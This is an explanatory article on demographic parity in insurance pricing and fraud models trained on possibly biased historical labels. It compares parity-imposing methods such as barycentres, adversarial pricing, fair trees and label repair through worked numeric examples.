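# Demographic parity in insurance models trained on historically biased labels

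## Labels, premiums and demographic parity

Insurers use statistical models to set premiums and to decide which applicants and claims to examine more closely. The models learn from past records. A motor insurer, for example, knows who claimed, how often and for how much, and looks for patterns that connect those amounts to details such as the driver's age, car and postcode. If police officers, doctors or claims handlers treated one group worse than another, traces of that treatment remain in the records, and a model that fits the records well will carry it into future premiums.

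Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, is one proposed remedy. It requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group. A protected group is a set of people who share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which law or ethics restricts different treatment. Demographic parity fits poorly with insurance, where much of the business is charging different prices for different risks. Whether it corrects an injustice or creates a new one depends on what errors, if any, the records contain.

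### What the models learn from

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In pricing, the label is an amount of money. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, define the pure premium as μ(x) = E[Y | X = x], where Y is the total annual loss on a policy and X is what the insurer knows about the policyholder. This is the expected claim cost of a policy with characteristics x. It excludes expenses and profit, which the insurer adds afterwards. Charpentier and colleagues also want any fitted model to have the balance property, which means that its average prediction equals the average loss, so that the premiums together pay for the claims.

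Insurers often estimate the pure premium in two parts. Claim frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure (usually a year of cover), and claim severity is the average cost per claim. If the two are independent, the pure premium is their product, as *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) sets out. A driver expected to make 0.08 claims a year at an average of 5,000 euros each has a pure premium of 400 euros.

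*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) notes that every policy period has a claim count, even if it is zero, while only the smaller subset with claims has a severity. An insurer therefore has far fewer records for checking whether its handlers paid one group too little than for comparing claim counts.

Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026) explain in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* that premiums for life and long-term care insurance come from the rates at which people move between states such as healthy, disabled and dead. The labels are these transitions rather than a single annual loss. Lim and colleagues turn them into counts per unit of exposure time, the same form as motor claim frequency.

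A risk class is a group of people whom an insurer treats alike because they share certain characteristics. The US Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a draft professional standard open for comment until May 2024, lists mortality rates, healthcare costs, and claim frequency and severity as examples of outcomes that risk classes should track. A model's label can instead be the underwriting decision. In *Predictive Modeling for Life Insurance*, a reprint of a 2010 text, Stehno and Guszcza (2018) describe models trained to predict the decisions made on applications from the previous 12 to 18 months. Such a model learns to reproduce underwriters' decisions, including their mistakes.

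Fraud labels depend even more on human judgement. A fraud model treats each claim as 0 or 1, and according to *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023), these values usually come from expert judgement on claims the company has investigated. Few claims are investigated. In the data behind *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020), which covers a couple of million claims from one insurer, investigators formally examined less than one percent of claims a year, and fewer than half of those examinations produced a known fraud label.

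The selection of claims for investigation can also reinforce itself. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that insurers commonly investigate all of the highest-scoring claims and none of the lowest-scoring ones, so nobody learns whether the low scores were right. Even an investigation may be inconclusive. According to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), the Norwegian insurer Fremtind labels a claim "fraud investigation" rather than "fraud" when strong suspicion remains but there is too little evidence to report it. The label therefore records what investigators could establish about the claims selected for investigation.

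### Parity for a class and for a price

For a model that sorts people or claims into classes, parity means equal rates of each predicted class. Elie, Hillairet and colleagues (2021), in *Fair active learning*, write it as

P(h(X,S) = k | S = 1) = P(h(X,S) = k | S = −1) for every class k,

where h is the classifier and S the protected attribute. They measure the violation by the largest gap over all classes. Suppose a model puts 50%, 30% and 20% of one group into the low, middle and high risk classes, and 35%, 35% and 30% of the other. The gaps are 15, 5 and 10 points, so the violation is 0.15.

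A fraud model produces a score, which the insurer converts into a class by picking a cut-off. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) observes that parity at one cut-off does not guarantee parity at another. An insurer that hires more investigators and lowers its cut-off could therefore break parity without changing the model. The paper proposes requiring the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups, which ensures parity at every cut-off.

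A premium is a number, not a class, so demographic parity requires predicted premiums to have the same distribution in every group. For example, the same share of each group pays under 300 euros, and the same share pays over 600. Mean parity is weaker and requires only that the average prediction be the same in every group. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) distinguishes a strong version based on distributions from a weak one based on moments such as the mean. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes that the strong version implies the weak one but not the reverse. If everyone in one group pays 450 euros, while half of the other group pays 300 and half pays 600, mean parity holds but demographic parity does not.

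Rescaling each group's predictions is enough to achieve mean parity. In the French motor data that Charpentier and colleagues used, the chance of a claim in a year was 8.67% overall, 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. Multiplying each group's predictions by the ratio of the overall claim rate to the group's own rate raises women's predictions by just under 6% and lowers men's by 3%. Charpentier and colleagues find this a bit too simplistic because it does not account for any other difference between the two distributions.

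The literature does not keep the terms "demographic parity" and "mean parity" distinct. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) defines demographic parity as equality of average premiums and measures it by the ratio of women's average premium to men's, so its results on "demographic parity" are about mean parity. It also states that equal averages make the premium statistically independent of the protected attribute, but the 300/600 example shows that they need not.

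Whether insurance pricing satisfies demographic parity also depends on which price is tested. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) describe how an insurer turns risk estimates into premiums in steps. The insurer assigns policyholders to tariff classes, averages the individual risk prices within each class, and may then shift money between classes. Each step can widen or narrow the difference between groups, so parity in the model's output does not guarantee parity in what people pay.

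Whether a tariff satisfies demographic parity also depends on the insurer's customers. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example of two companies that consider the same rating factor. The factor is slightly correlated (0.1) with the protected attribute among the first company's customers and uncorrelated with it among the second's. Under parity, only the second company may use the factor.

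### What the definitions leave out

None of these formulas uses the label Y, which sets parity apart from most rival criteria. Equal opportunity, for example, requires that people whose true label is favourable be recognised at the same rate in every group, and nobody can check that without trusting the labels. A model that perfectly reproduced biased outcomes would pass the equal opportunity test. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) makes this point and calls parity a "label-agnostic safeguard". *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) adopts parity for a similar reason, in a setting where the only labels available are error-prone judgements from a crowd of annotators. Actuaries also have a practical motive for using parity. Lim and colleagues note that criteria which condition on the outcome are awkward to use when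 the outcome is an amount of money and not a category.

Even under demographic parity, the labels are still used to train the model. They still determine who pays more than whom within each group and, through the balance property, the total that the insurer collects. Parity removes only the recorded difference between groups.

Demographic parity also permits a good deal of error. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) uses a made-up set of insurance claims in which a model classes 42% of men's claims and 67% of women's as legitimate. A second model achieves parity by raising the men's figure to 67%, but it catches only 3 of the 12 illegitimate claims by men, compared with 6 of the 9 by women.

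### Three meanings of historical bias

"Historical bias" in insurance data can refer to at least three situations.

The recorded outcome may be wrong. An officer may blame the wrong driver, or an investigator may mark an honest claim as fraud. If these errors affect one group more often, that group looks riskier than it is. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, class this as measurement bias and show that uneven scrutiny is enough to cause it. When managers watch one group of factory workers more closely, they find more errors there, and the higher count then seems to justify more watching. The same feedback loop can arise when insurers investigate one group more closely for fraud.

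A label may also be recorded accurately but measure the wrong thing. Suresh and Guttag give the example of using "diagnosed with condition X" as a stand-in for "has condition X" when doctors miss the condition more often in women. Similarly, an insurer might use medical spending to measure medical need. If a group receives less care for the same illness, its spending is lower and its members look healthier than they are. Whether this makes spending a bad label depends on its use. Spending is the quantity an insurer needs to calculate a pure premium, but it may be a poor guide to which patients should get extra help.

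Labels can also be accurate but reflect past injustice. Charpentier and colleagues describe the American "residential security maps" of 1935, which outlined in red the neighbourhoods considered riskiest for mortgages. Many buildings there were dilapidated. In the 1970s, sociologists noticed that the red areas, where insurers did not want to offer cover, also had a high proportion of Black residents. A run-down house may well cost more to insure, and an accurate record of that cost can still reflect the effects of decades of withheld investment. Suresh and Guttag reserve the term "historical bias" for this case, in which bias remains even when measurement is perfect.

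Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, make the same distinction for hiring. "Life's bias" separates people's innate potential from the abilities they develop, and measurement bias separates those abilities from what appears on a CV. For a household, the corresponding quantities would be the risk it would carry under just conditions, the risk it does carry, and the claims on file.

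From here on, label bias means a difference between the recorded label and the outcome that fair treatment or correct measurement would have given, where that difference depends on group membership. "Fair treatment" must refer only to how the officer, doctor or claims handler treated the person in the recorded event. If it included earlier treatment in housing and schooling, nearly every difference between groups would count as label bias, and the term would no longer separate false records from true ones. By this definition, the first two situations involve label bias but the redlined house does not, however unjust its history.

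An insurer can rarely tell from the data alone whether structural discrimination changed the real outcomes or only the record is wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers a disparity in lending outcomes under each assumption. When only the record is wrong, the model's accuracy against the true outcome falls steadily as the bias grows, but measuring that fall requires the true outcome, which insurers usually lack outside a simulation. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) treats "what you see is what you get" as an assumption about the world that people bring to the data.

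### The same constraint in three situations

A hypothetical example shows how much that assumption matters. Groups A and B are the same size. Recorded claim costs average 400 euros a year per driver in A and 500 in B. The average claim is 5,000 euros in both groups, so the gap comes from claim frequency, which is 0.08 a year per driver in A and 0.10 in B. A model trained on these records sets average premiums of 400 euros for A and 500 for B. If the insurer imposes demographic parity and keeps total premiums the same, the average becomes 450 euros in both groups. For simplicity, every driver in this example then pays exactly 450 euros.

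Now suppose that police and claims handlers wrongly blamed B's drivers for some accidents, and that B's true frequency is also 0.08, so its fair cost is 400. Parity makes the two prices equal, as they should be, but the false claims are still in the total, so both groups overpay by 50.

Suppose instead that the 500 is accurate. Then A pays 50 per driver above its expected cost, B pays 50 below, and the insurer breaks even. This is a cross-subsidy, in which one group pays more than its expected cost so that another can pay less. If bad roads or old housing policy caused B's higher cost, some people will welcome the transfer as compensation, but A's drivers pay for it.

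Finally, suppose the insurer habitually underpaid B's claims, which should have averaged 6,000 euros. The ledger accurately records what the company paid, but it is a poor guide to the losses the company had promised to cover. B's fair cost is 600 euros and the fair average over both groups is 500, so a premium of 450 brings in 50 euros per person too little to cover fair claims.

| Cause of the gap | B's fair cost | A pays, against fair cost | B pays, against fair cost | Insurer, per head |
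|---|---|---|---|---|
| B wrongly blamed | 400 | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| The 500 is real | 500 | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| B's claims underpaid | 600 | +50 | −150 | −50 |

Group A overpays by 50 in every row. The insurer's column would be the same if the insurer ignored parity and charged 400 and 500, since the total would not change. Parity changes the difference between the groups' premiums, and it moves that difference toward the fair one only in the first row. In the last row, the fair difference is 200, the recorded difference is 100, and parity reduces the difference in premiums to zero.

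The insurer would have the surplus in the first row only if the right drivers were blamed, and the shortfall in the last row only if it paid B's claims in full. Until then, it really does pay out 500 a head for B in the first case, and 450 covers its costs in the second. The parity price of 450 also depends on the groups being equal in size. If B made up three quarters of the customers, the parity price would be 475, and in the middle row A would overpay by 75 while B saved 25.

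## The view that parity should be imposed when labels are distrusted

Like equal opportunity, most alternatives to demographic parity rely on recorded outcomes. Equalised odds requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same recorded outcome. Predictive parity requires recorded outcomes to be independent of the attribute among people with the same prediction. Errors in the recorded outcomes therefore make these tests inaccurate too.

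The wrongly blamed drivers in group B have a recorded cost of 500 euros and a fair cost of 400. An auditor testing for predictive parity looks up the recorded cost of drivers with a 500-euro premium, finds that it is 500 euros, and passes the model.

Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use the recorded labels. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* advises actuaries that equalised odds is feasible only if historical bias has not affected the target, and that parity becomes crucial when there is reason to fear that it has. Elie and colleagues give similar advice on labelling insurance data. They write that the usual response to unreliable labels is to relabel the uncertain cases, but that an insurer can enforce parity where social or historical bias makes the target itself untrustworthy.

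### The premise that does the work

Distrust of the labels justifies imposing parity only if the groups would have had equal outcomes under fair treatment. Showing that the labels are faulty does not establish this. If it is true, any gap between the groups in the recorded outcomes is an error, and so is the same gap in a model's predictions.

Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018) make this premise explicit in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*. They observe that a classifier satisfying parity must distribute its predictions differently from its training labels, so the labels are "wrong" relative to its predictions. Their method gives each person a second, unobserved label that an unbiased process would have produced, and specifies how often the recorded label differs from it in each group.

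Suppose underwriters approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the insurer believes the right rate was 50% for both. The method then assumes that underwriters refused 20% of the people in B who deserved approval (10 of every 50) and approved 20% of the people in A who deserved refusal. During training, it treats a refusal in B as weaker evidence than a refusal in A, without identifying which decisions were wrong. Seen this way, imposing parity is a claim about how many past decisions were wrong and in which direction.

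Equal average outcomes alone justify only mean parity. Suppose every driver in group A has a fair claim frequency of 0.08 a year, while half of group B's drivers have 0.04 and the other half 0.12. If the cost per claim is the same, the correct premiums have the same average in both groups but different distributions. Justifying equal premium distributions also requires assuming that the insurer's information separates good risks from bad ones equally well in both groups.

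### Who holds the view

Machine learning researchers took up this idea before actuaries did. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, warned that undesirable dependencies in training data carry over to a classifier's predictions. They defined the task as finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, described such training data more bluntly as exhibiting unlawful discrimination.

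Lim and colleagues report that parity is now the usual choice among actuarial methods that rely on group fairness. Charpentier and colleagues motivate their version by noting that pricing discrimination can often be attributed to historical biases in the data.

Simon, Denuit and Trufin (2025), in *DPTree and DPForest*, adopt parity without disputing the claims data. They start from the European ban on gender-based premiums, which they read as a demand for equal treatment even where risks differ. They accept that this automatically transfers money from low risks to high risks, but agree with Baumann and Loi, two critics of parity in insurance, that another criterion suits an insurer that wants to avoid these transfers.

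The two positions recommend the same constraint. Proof that the records are accurate would defeat the argument from distrusted labels but would not affect the argument of Simon and colleagues.

### Shifting a classifier's scores

Parity can be imposed before training (by changing the data), during training, or afterwards. The last option, post-processing, leaves the trained model unchanged and changes how the insurer turns its scores into decisions. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) gives the most accurate way to do this for any number of classes.

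An ordinary classifier estimates the probability p_k(x,s) that a person with characteristics x in group s belongs to class k, and picks the most probable class. The version with exact parity picks the class with the largest value of

π_s · p_k(x,s) − s · β_k,

where s is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, π_s is the group's share of the population, and β_k is a shift for class k. A positive β_k makes class k harder to enter for the +1 group and easier for the −1 group.

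For example, suppose two groups are the same size and a model puts too many of the −1 group into the high-risk class. The fitted shifts might be 0.03 for low risk, 0 for middle and −0.03 for high. A driver has probabilities of 36%, 22% and 42% for the three classes, which become 0.18, 0.11 and 0.21 after multiplying by one half. In the +1 group, the driver's adjusted scores are 0.15, 0.11 and 0.24, so the driver is classed as high risk. The same driver in the −1 group would have scores of 0.21, 0.11 and 0.18 and be classed as low risk.

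Denis and colleagues take each person's largest adjusted score, average these scores within each group, add the two averages, and choose the shifts β_k that minimize the sum. A small increase in β_k changes the sum in proportion to the difference between the groups' rates of assignment to class k. At the minimum no small change can reduce the sum, so this difference must be zero for every class, which is parity.

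Once the model exists, this method of imposing parity uses no labels, only people's characteristics, their group and the model's scores. Elie and colleagues chose it for insurance partly because insurers hold many unlabelled records, and a larger pool of records gives a better guarantee of parity.

With two classes, the rule reduces to a separate cut-off for each group, at 1/2 + sβ/(2π_s). If the positive class is "pay the claim without further checks", β = 0.05, and the groups make up 80% and 20% of claimants, then claimants in the larger group need a score of about 53% and those in the smaller group need 37.5%. The smaller group's cut-off moves four times as far from 50% because each person who changes class there changes the group's rate four times as much.

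Denis and colleagues also prove that if the insurer tolerates a parity violation of ε, the expected violation is at most ε + C/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled records and C is a constant that depends on the number of classes and the share of the smaller group. Quadrupling the number of records therefore halves the maximum excess over ε. The result holds for any underlying model, even a poor one, which will appeal to someone who distrusts the labels. But a model trained on random labels would also satisfy the bound, because the guarantee covers only equality between the groups and not whether the decisions are good.

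The shifts need to be fitted on different data from the model. When Denis and colleagues fitted them on the same records they had used to train a random forest (an average of many decision trees), the corrected classifier could violate parity more than the uncorrected one. They solved the problem by splitting the sample, using one part to train the forest and the other to fit the shifts.

The insurer must also know each person's group when it makes the decision, and treating people differently by group may itself be unlawful. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) covers the case where the group is unavailable by training a second classifier to estimate it from the other characteristics. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) extends the use of unlabelled data to numerical predictions, such as premiums.

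### Averaging premiums at the same percentile

For premiums, Charpentier and colleagues use a Wasserstein barycentre, which is a kind of average of whole distributions. The calculation for one policyholder is short. Find the percentile of the person's premium within their own group. Look up the premium at the same percentile in the other group. Then average the two, weighting each by its group's share of customers. For a policyholder in group A with original premium m, the new premium is

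m* = P(A) · m + P(B) · F_B⁻¹(F_A(m)),

where F_A(m) is the share of A's premiums at or below m, and F_B⁻¹ converts that share back into a premium in group B.

Suppose premiums average 400 euros in A and 500 in B, and the two distributions have the same shape, so that B's premium is 100 euros higher at every percentile. A driver in A who pays 410 has a counterpart at the same percentile in B who pays 510. If the groups are equal in size, both now pay the average, 460. Averaging this way at every percentile makes the two distributions identical, with a mean of 450. If B made up three quarters of the customers, both drivers would pay 485.

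People keep their rank within their own group, and total premium income does not change. Of the many price lists that would satisfy parity, this one has the smallest average squared change in premiums from the original model. In the example with equal groups, everyone's premium moves by 50 euros, for an average squared change of 2,500. Cutting all of B's premiums by 100 euros would also equalise the distributions, but the average squared change would be 5,000. This is a slightly odd advantage for someone who distrusts the labels, since the method keeps premiums as close as possible to those of a model trained on those labels.

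When the distributions differ in shape, the correction varies from person to person. In the French motor data, if a logistic regression, a boosted model and a random forest each predict a 10% chance of a claim for a woman, the correction raises those predictions to 10.38%, 10.49% and 12.80% respectively. A random forest prediction of 20% rises only to 21.12%, so that model's correction is proportionally much smaller for women with higher predicted risk.

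When predictions are corrected for age, simple scaling lowers a young driver's predicted chance of a claim from 20% to 14.84%. The barycentre lowers it to 9.93% with the random forest but raises it to 21.82% with the logistic regression. It can raise a prediction because it compares percentiles. If 20% is only moderately high among young drivers, the older driver at the same percentile may have a higher prediction, even though older drivers have fewer claims on average. Parity between age groups therefore does not lower every young driver's premium, and which premiums fall depends heavily on the underlying model.

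### Setting prices against an adversary

Training-time methods build the constraint into the model itself. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, train two models against each other. One sets the premium. The other, the adversary, sees only the premium and tries to guess the policyholder's protected attribute. The pricing model minimises

(pricing error) − λ × (adversary's error),

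so it gains from predicting claims well and from making the adversary fail. Training alternates between several steps that improve the adversary and one step that improves the pricing model. With λ = 0 the result is an ordinary pricing model. As λ grows, the premium carries less and less information about the attribute. In the ideal end state, the best possible adversary can do no better than guess from the groups' shares of the portfolio.

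If an adversary cannot beat this guess, parity holds for an attribute with two values but may not hold for a continuous attribute such as age. An adversary trained on squared error tries to predict the average age at each premium, so it cannot beat the guess if that average is always 45. Parity would still fail if one premium went only to 45-year-olds and another to an even mix of people aged 20 and 70.

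Grari and colleagues therefore replace the guessing game with a stronger measure of dependence, the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation:

HGR(U,V) = max over f and g of the correlation between f(U) and g(V).

Ordinary correlation detects mainly straight-line relationships. For example, a standard normal variable and its cosine have zero correlation, although the first completely determines the second. The HGR measure is the highest correlation over all transformations of both variables. It equals zero only if the variables are independent, so reducing it to zero between premium and age gives full demographic parity. Because it is impossible to search all transformations, two neural networks approximate the best pair. The measured value is therefore an estimate, and weak networks could miss remaining dependence.

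Much of the paper concerns where in the pricing process to apply the fairness penalty. Insurers often build separate scores for the area and the vehicle, then feed them into a final pricing model. If the penalty acts only on the final model, that model may have to give the whole area score less weight to remove the part connected with gender, losing useful information about road risk. Grari and colleagues instead train the area score, the vehicle score and the premium together, so that the penalty can reshape each component. They argue that adding a generic fairness algorithm to the traditional process can be counterproductive.

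### Trees that keep each risk class balanced

Simon and colleagues build parity into decision trees, which are easier to inspect. A regression tree divides policyholders step by step with questions such as "is the car's power above 80?" The final groups, called leaves, serve as risk classes, and everyone in a leaf pays its average claim cost. An ordinary tree uses the split that most improves the predictions. In the paper's Belgian data, men drove more powerful cars than women (80 against 69 on average), so a split on power would tend to put more men in one branch, and the premium would then partly reveal the driver's gender.

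DPTree considers only splits that leave each branch with the same proportion of men as the whole portfolio, and chooses the most predictive of these. In a portfolio of 1,000 drivers, 600 of them men, a split on the car's power might produce two branches of 500, one with 250 men and the other with 350. The algorithm rejects this split because the branches are 50% and 70% men, while the portfolio is 60% men. It can consider a split on the car's age that produces a branch of 400 with 240 men and a branch of 600 with 360, since both are 60% men. If every leaf has the same gender mix, men and women are spread across the leaves in the same proportions, so their premiums have the same distribution.

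Exact balance rules out many useful splits, so the method allows a margin. If the share of men is 60%, a 5% margin is 3 percentage points, so each branch must contain between 57% and 63% men. The tree needs each driver's gender during training but, unlike the barycentre and the group-specific cut-offs, does not need it to quote a price.

DPForest averages many such trees (1,000 in the Belgian application), each grown on a different random sample. Averaging makes the predictions more stable but weakens the guarantee of demographic parity. For example, two trees might each assign a premium of 300 to half of the men and half of the women, and 600 to everyone else. If both trees give each man the same premium but give each woman different premiums, the averaged premium is 300 for half the men, 600 for the other half, and 450 for every woman. Each tree satisfies demographic parity, but their average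 satisfies only mean parity.

An insurer using DPForest therefore has to test the final premiums. Simon and colleagues did so on a fifth of their 234,178 policies with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test rejects parity when its statistic exceeds 1.358. An unconstrained forest scored 7.092. Forests with margins of 1%, 2% and 3% scored between 1.7 and 2.6 and also failed, those with margins of 4% and 5% passed, and the one with 6% failed. Simon and colleagues attribute this odd pattern to the other settings, such as tree depth, which they tuned separately for each margin. The weaker guarantee for averages may also have contributed.

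The barycentre scored 2.210 on the same policies and failed, while DPForest with a 5% margin scored 1.063 and passed. Simon and colleagues conclude that, of the methods compared, only theirs achieves parity on these data. But the comparison favours DPForest, because they chose the 5% margin for passing the test on those same policies. The test covers almost 47,000 policies, so even a small difference between men's and women's premiums is enough for a method to fail. Testing both methods on a new sample would be fairer.

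Any of these methods can also lose parity after launch. Simon and colleagues point out that the new premiums will attract some kinds of customer and put off others, which changes the gender mix within risk classes.

### Removing part of the gap

An insurer may believe that biased records explain some of the gap between groups but not all of it. It can then move premiums only part of the way to parity. If m is the original premium and m* the parity premium, the partial version is

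(1 − t) · m + t · m*,

with t between 0 and 1. In the example with equal groups, t = 0.5 turns premiums of 410 and 510 into 435 and 485, so half the 100-euro gap remains. Total income stays the same for every t, because m and m* have the same average.

The other methods are tuned by the tolerated violation ε, the adversary's weight λ or the tree's margin, which are harder to relate to a belief about the labels. Denis and colleagues concede that a chosen ε has no convincing interpretation, although some practitioners tolerate 0.2 as a rule of thumb. The meaning of t is plainer, at least when the distributions have the same shape, because it is the share of the gap that the insurer attributes to error. But the insurer cannot determine that share from the premiums or the claims file.

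*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) relaxes parity differently, imposing it only at chosen quantiles or thresholds. An insurer worried about affordability could require the same share of each group to pay more than 600 euros, without constraining the rest of the price distribution. Adding more thresholds brings the result closer to full parity. Localized parity suits an insurer that cares about a particular consequence of its prices, but it does less for one that distrusts the labels, unless the suspected errors are concentrated near the chosen thresholds.

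### The right common level

Parity closes the gap between groups but does not ensure that they meet at the correct level. Partial parity has the same weakness. Suppose false blame accounts for 60 euros of the 100-euro gap between groups A and B, so that fair costs are 400 and 440 euros. If an insurer somehow knew this and set t = 0.6, it would charge average premiums of 430 and 470 euros. The gap would be correct, but both groups would pay an average of 30 euros too much.

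Kehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method's target rate cannot be estimated from the data. They consider the average of the groups' recorded rates, the higher rate and the lower one, and find the average the safest choice because it is easier for the method to reach and reduces accuracy only slightly. But they measure accuracy against the biased labels, so the small reduction is not evidence that the average is the true rate.

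Setting the barycentre's weights involves the same choice. Drivers at 410 and 510 both pay 410 if all the weight is on group A, and 510 if it is all on group B. Both price lists satisfy parity. A's level is right if handlers wrongly blamed B's drivers, and B's level is right if they wrongly cleared A's drivers of causing accidents. The recorded averages could be 400 and 500 in either case, so the data cannot show which level is right.

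A defender of parity can reasonably answer that an insurer's premiums must cover the claims it actually pays. The balance property therefore fixes the average premium, regardless of who was really at fault, and parity only determines how the total is divided among policyholders. Charpentier and colleagues keep the average fixed by weighting the groups by size.

A fraud model has no total bill to cover, so parity does not determine the common flag rate. If the model flags 6% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's, the insurer can satisfy parity by flagging 6%, 8% or 10% of both, and may end up choosing based on how many investigators it has. If 6% of claims are fraudulent in both groups, a common rate of 8% means at least a quarter of the flagged claims are honest, and A's honest claimants face more investigations than they would without the correction.

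## The view that the labels should be repaired first

If the fault lies in the records, a natural response is to correct them before training an ordinary model. Requiring the model to flag every group at the same rate does not identify which flagged claims are honest, so it may change the predictions for the wrong people.

Suppose all the false blame in group B came from the police of one city, where half of B's drivers live. Those drivers have a recorded cost of 600 euros and the rest of B have 400, so the group's average is 500. The fair cost is 400 for everyone, including group A. If an insurer equalises the group averages by adding 50 euros to every premium in A and taking 50 off every premium in B, it will charge 450 in A, 550 to B's drivers in the city and 350 to the rest of B. The drivers wronged by the police still pay the most, and the rest of B get a discount for an injustice they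 did not suffer. The barycentre would not fix this, because it preserves the order of premiums within each group. Deleting the false claims would bring every premium to 400.

Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, argue that most fairness methods adjust the model, although the bias is often in the training data. Repair is also practical, because any learning algorithm can use a repaired dataset and the insurer needs the protected attribute only while preparing the data. Kamiran and Calders consider it contradictory to use the attribute in a decision that is not supposed to depend on it. Deleting the attribute is not enough to remove the disparity. In Kamiran and Calders's US census data, a decision tree's rate of high-income predictions differed between men and women by 16.5 percentage points when sex was an input and 16.7 when it was not.

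### Massaging

The oldest automatic method for repairing labels is massaging, which Kamiran and Calders developed starting in 2009. It changes some labels in each group until both groups have the same share of favourable labels.

Suppose underwriters considered 100 applicants from each group and accepted 50 from A and 30 from B. Massaging starts by training a model on these decisions and using it to score every applicant's chance of acceptance. It then lists the refused applicants from B, starting with the highest score, and the accepted applicants from A, starting with the lowest. The number of labels to change in each list is

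M = (gap in acceptance rates) × (size of A) × (size of B) / (total) = 0.20 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10.

The insurer relabels the ten best-scoring refusals in group B as acceptances and the ten worst-scoring acceptances in group A as refusals. Each group then has 40 acceptances, and the insurer trains its final model on the altered data.

Kamiran and Calders prove that fewer changes could not equalise the rates while keeping the total at 80 acceptances. They keep the total fixed because they have in mind banks with limited loans or universities with limited places. An insurer may have no such limit. Changing 20 refusals in B to acceptances would also equalise the rates with 20 changes, at 50 acceptances per group. If underwriters had wrongly refused people in B and treated A correctly, that would be the right repair, and massaging would wrongly change ten acceptances in A to refusals.

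Massaging uses a model's scores to choose which labels to change, but those scores need not be evidence that the original decisions were wrong. In Kamiran and Calders's example of ten job applicants, massaging swaps the labels of a rejected woman, whom the model gives a 40% chance of acceptance, and an accepted man, whom it gives 69%. Applying a 50% cut-off to these scores would produce the same two decisions the employer made. The only evidence against those decisions is that the employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women.

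### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every label unchanged and adjusts how much each record counts in training. A record's weight is the expected number of records with the same group and label if group and label were independent, divided by the actual number. In the same data, 40% of all applicants were accepted, so independence would give 40 acceptances among the 100 applicants in group B. There are 30, so each gets a weight of 40/30 ≈ 1.33.

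| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, accepted | 30 | 1.33 | 40 |
| B, refused | 70 | 0.86 | 60 |
| A, accepted | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| A, refused | 50 | 1.20 | 60 |

Reweighing does not require judging any particular underwriting decision to be wrong, but it reduces the weight of all 70 refusals in B equally, whether a refusal was plainly prejudiced or one that any underwriter would have made. It is still used, perhaps because it is so simple, and the open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes it.

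A related method, preferential sampling, duplicates some records and removes others, choosing those nearest the boundary between acceptance and refusal. With a decision tree on the census data, it cut the gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Some of the gap remained because balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions. Kamiran and Calders found that repairs carry over best to models that follow individual records closely. When they had a nearest-neighbour model average over more neighbours, both its accuracy and its remaining gap rose. An insurer's regression model, which averages over many policies, would probably also keep more of the gap.

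### A model of the biased labeller

Kamiran and Calders gave rules for balancing the data without a theory of how the labels had gone wrong. Jiang and Nachum supplied one. In their model, every person has a true probability y_true of a favourable label, and these probabilities satisfy parity. A labeller who wants to be accurate but is biased against some group replaces them with y_bias. Of all the sets of probabilities with a given violation of parity, y_bias is the one closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). It follows that

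y_bias(y|x) ∝ y_true(y|x) · exp(−λ · c(x,y)),

where c expresses the parity constraint and λ the strength of the bias.

Under parity, c has the same value for everyone in a group with a given label. The bias therefore multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for every member of the group. If it halves the odds, someone with a true chance of 90% drops to 82%, someone at 50% drops to 33%, and someone at 10% drops to 5%. The chance falls most for people near the middle, which is roughly what would happen if prejudice mattered mainly when the underwriter was in doubt.

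The repair reverses the factor by weighting the records. To undo a halving, it gives favourable records in that group a weight of 2/3 and unfavourable ones 1/3, so that a favourable record counts twice as much. In the underwriting example, if the underwriters know nothing about applicants except their group, raising B's acceptance rate from 30% to 40% requires a favourable weight 1.56 times the unfavourable one. Reweighing gives the same ratio, with weights of 1.33 and 0.86. The methods differ once the model uses other characteristics. Reweighing stops when the data are balanced, while Jiang and Nachum train a model, measure the gap in its predictions, adjust λ to reduce the gap, and train again.

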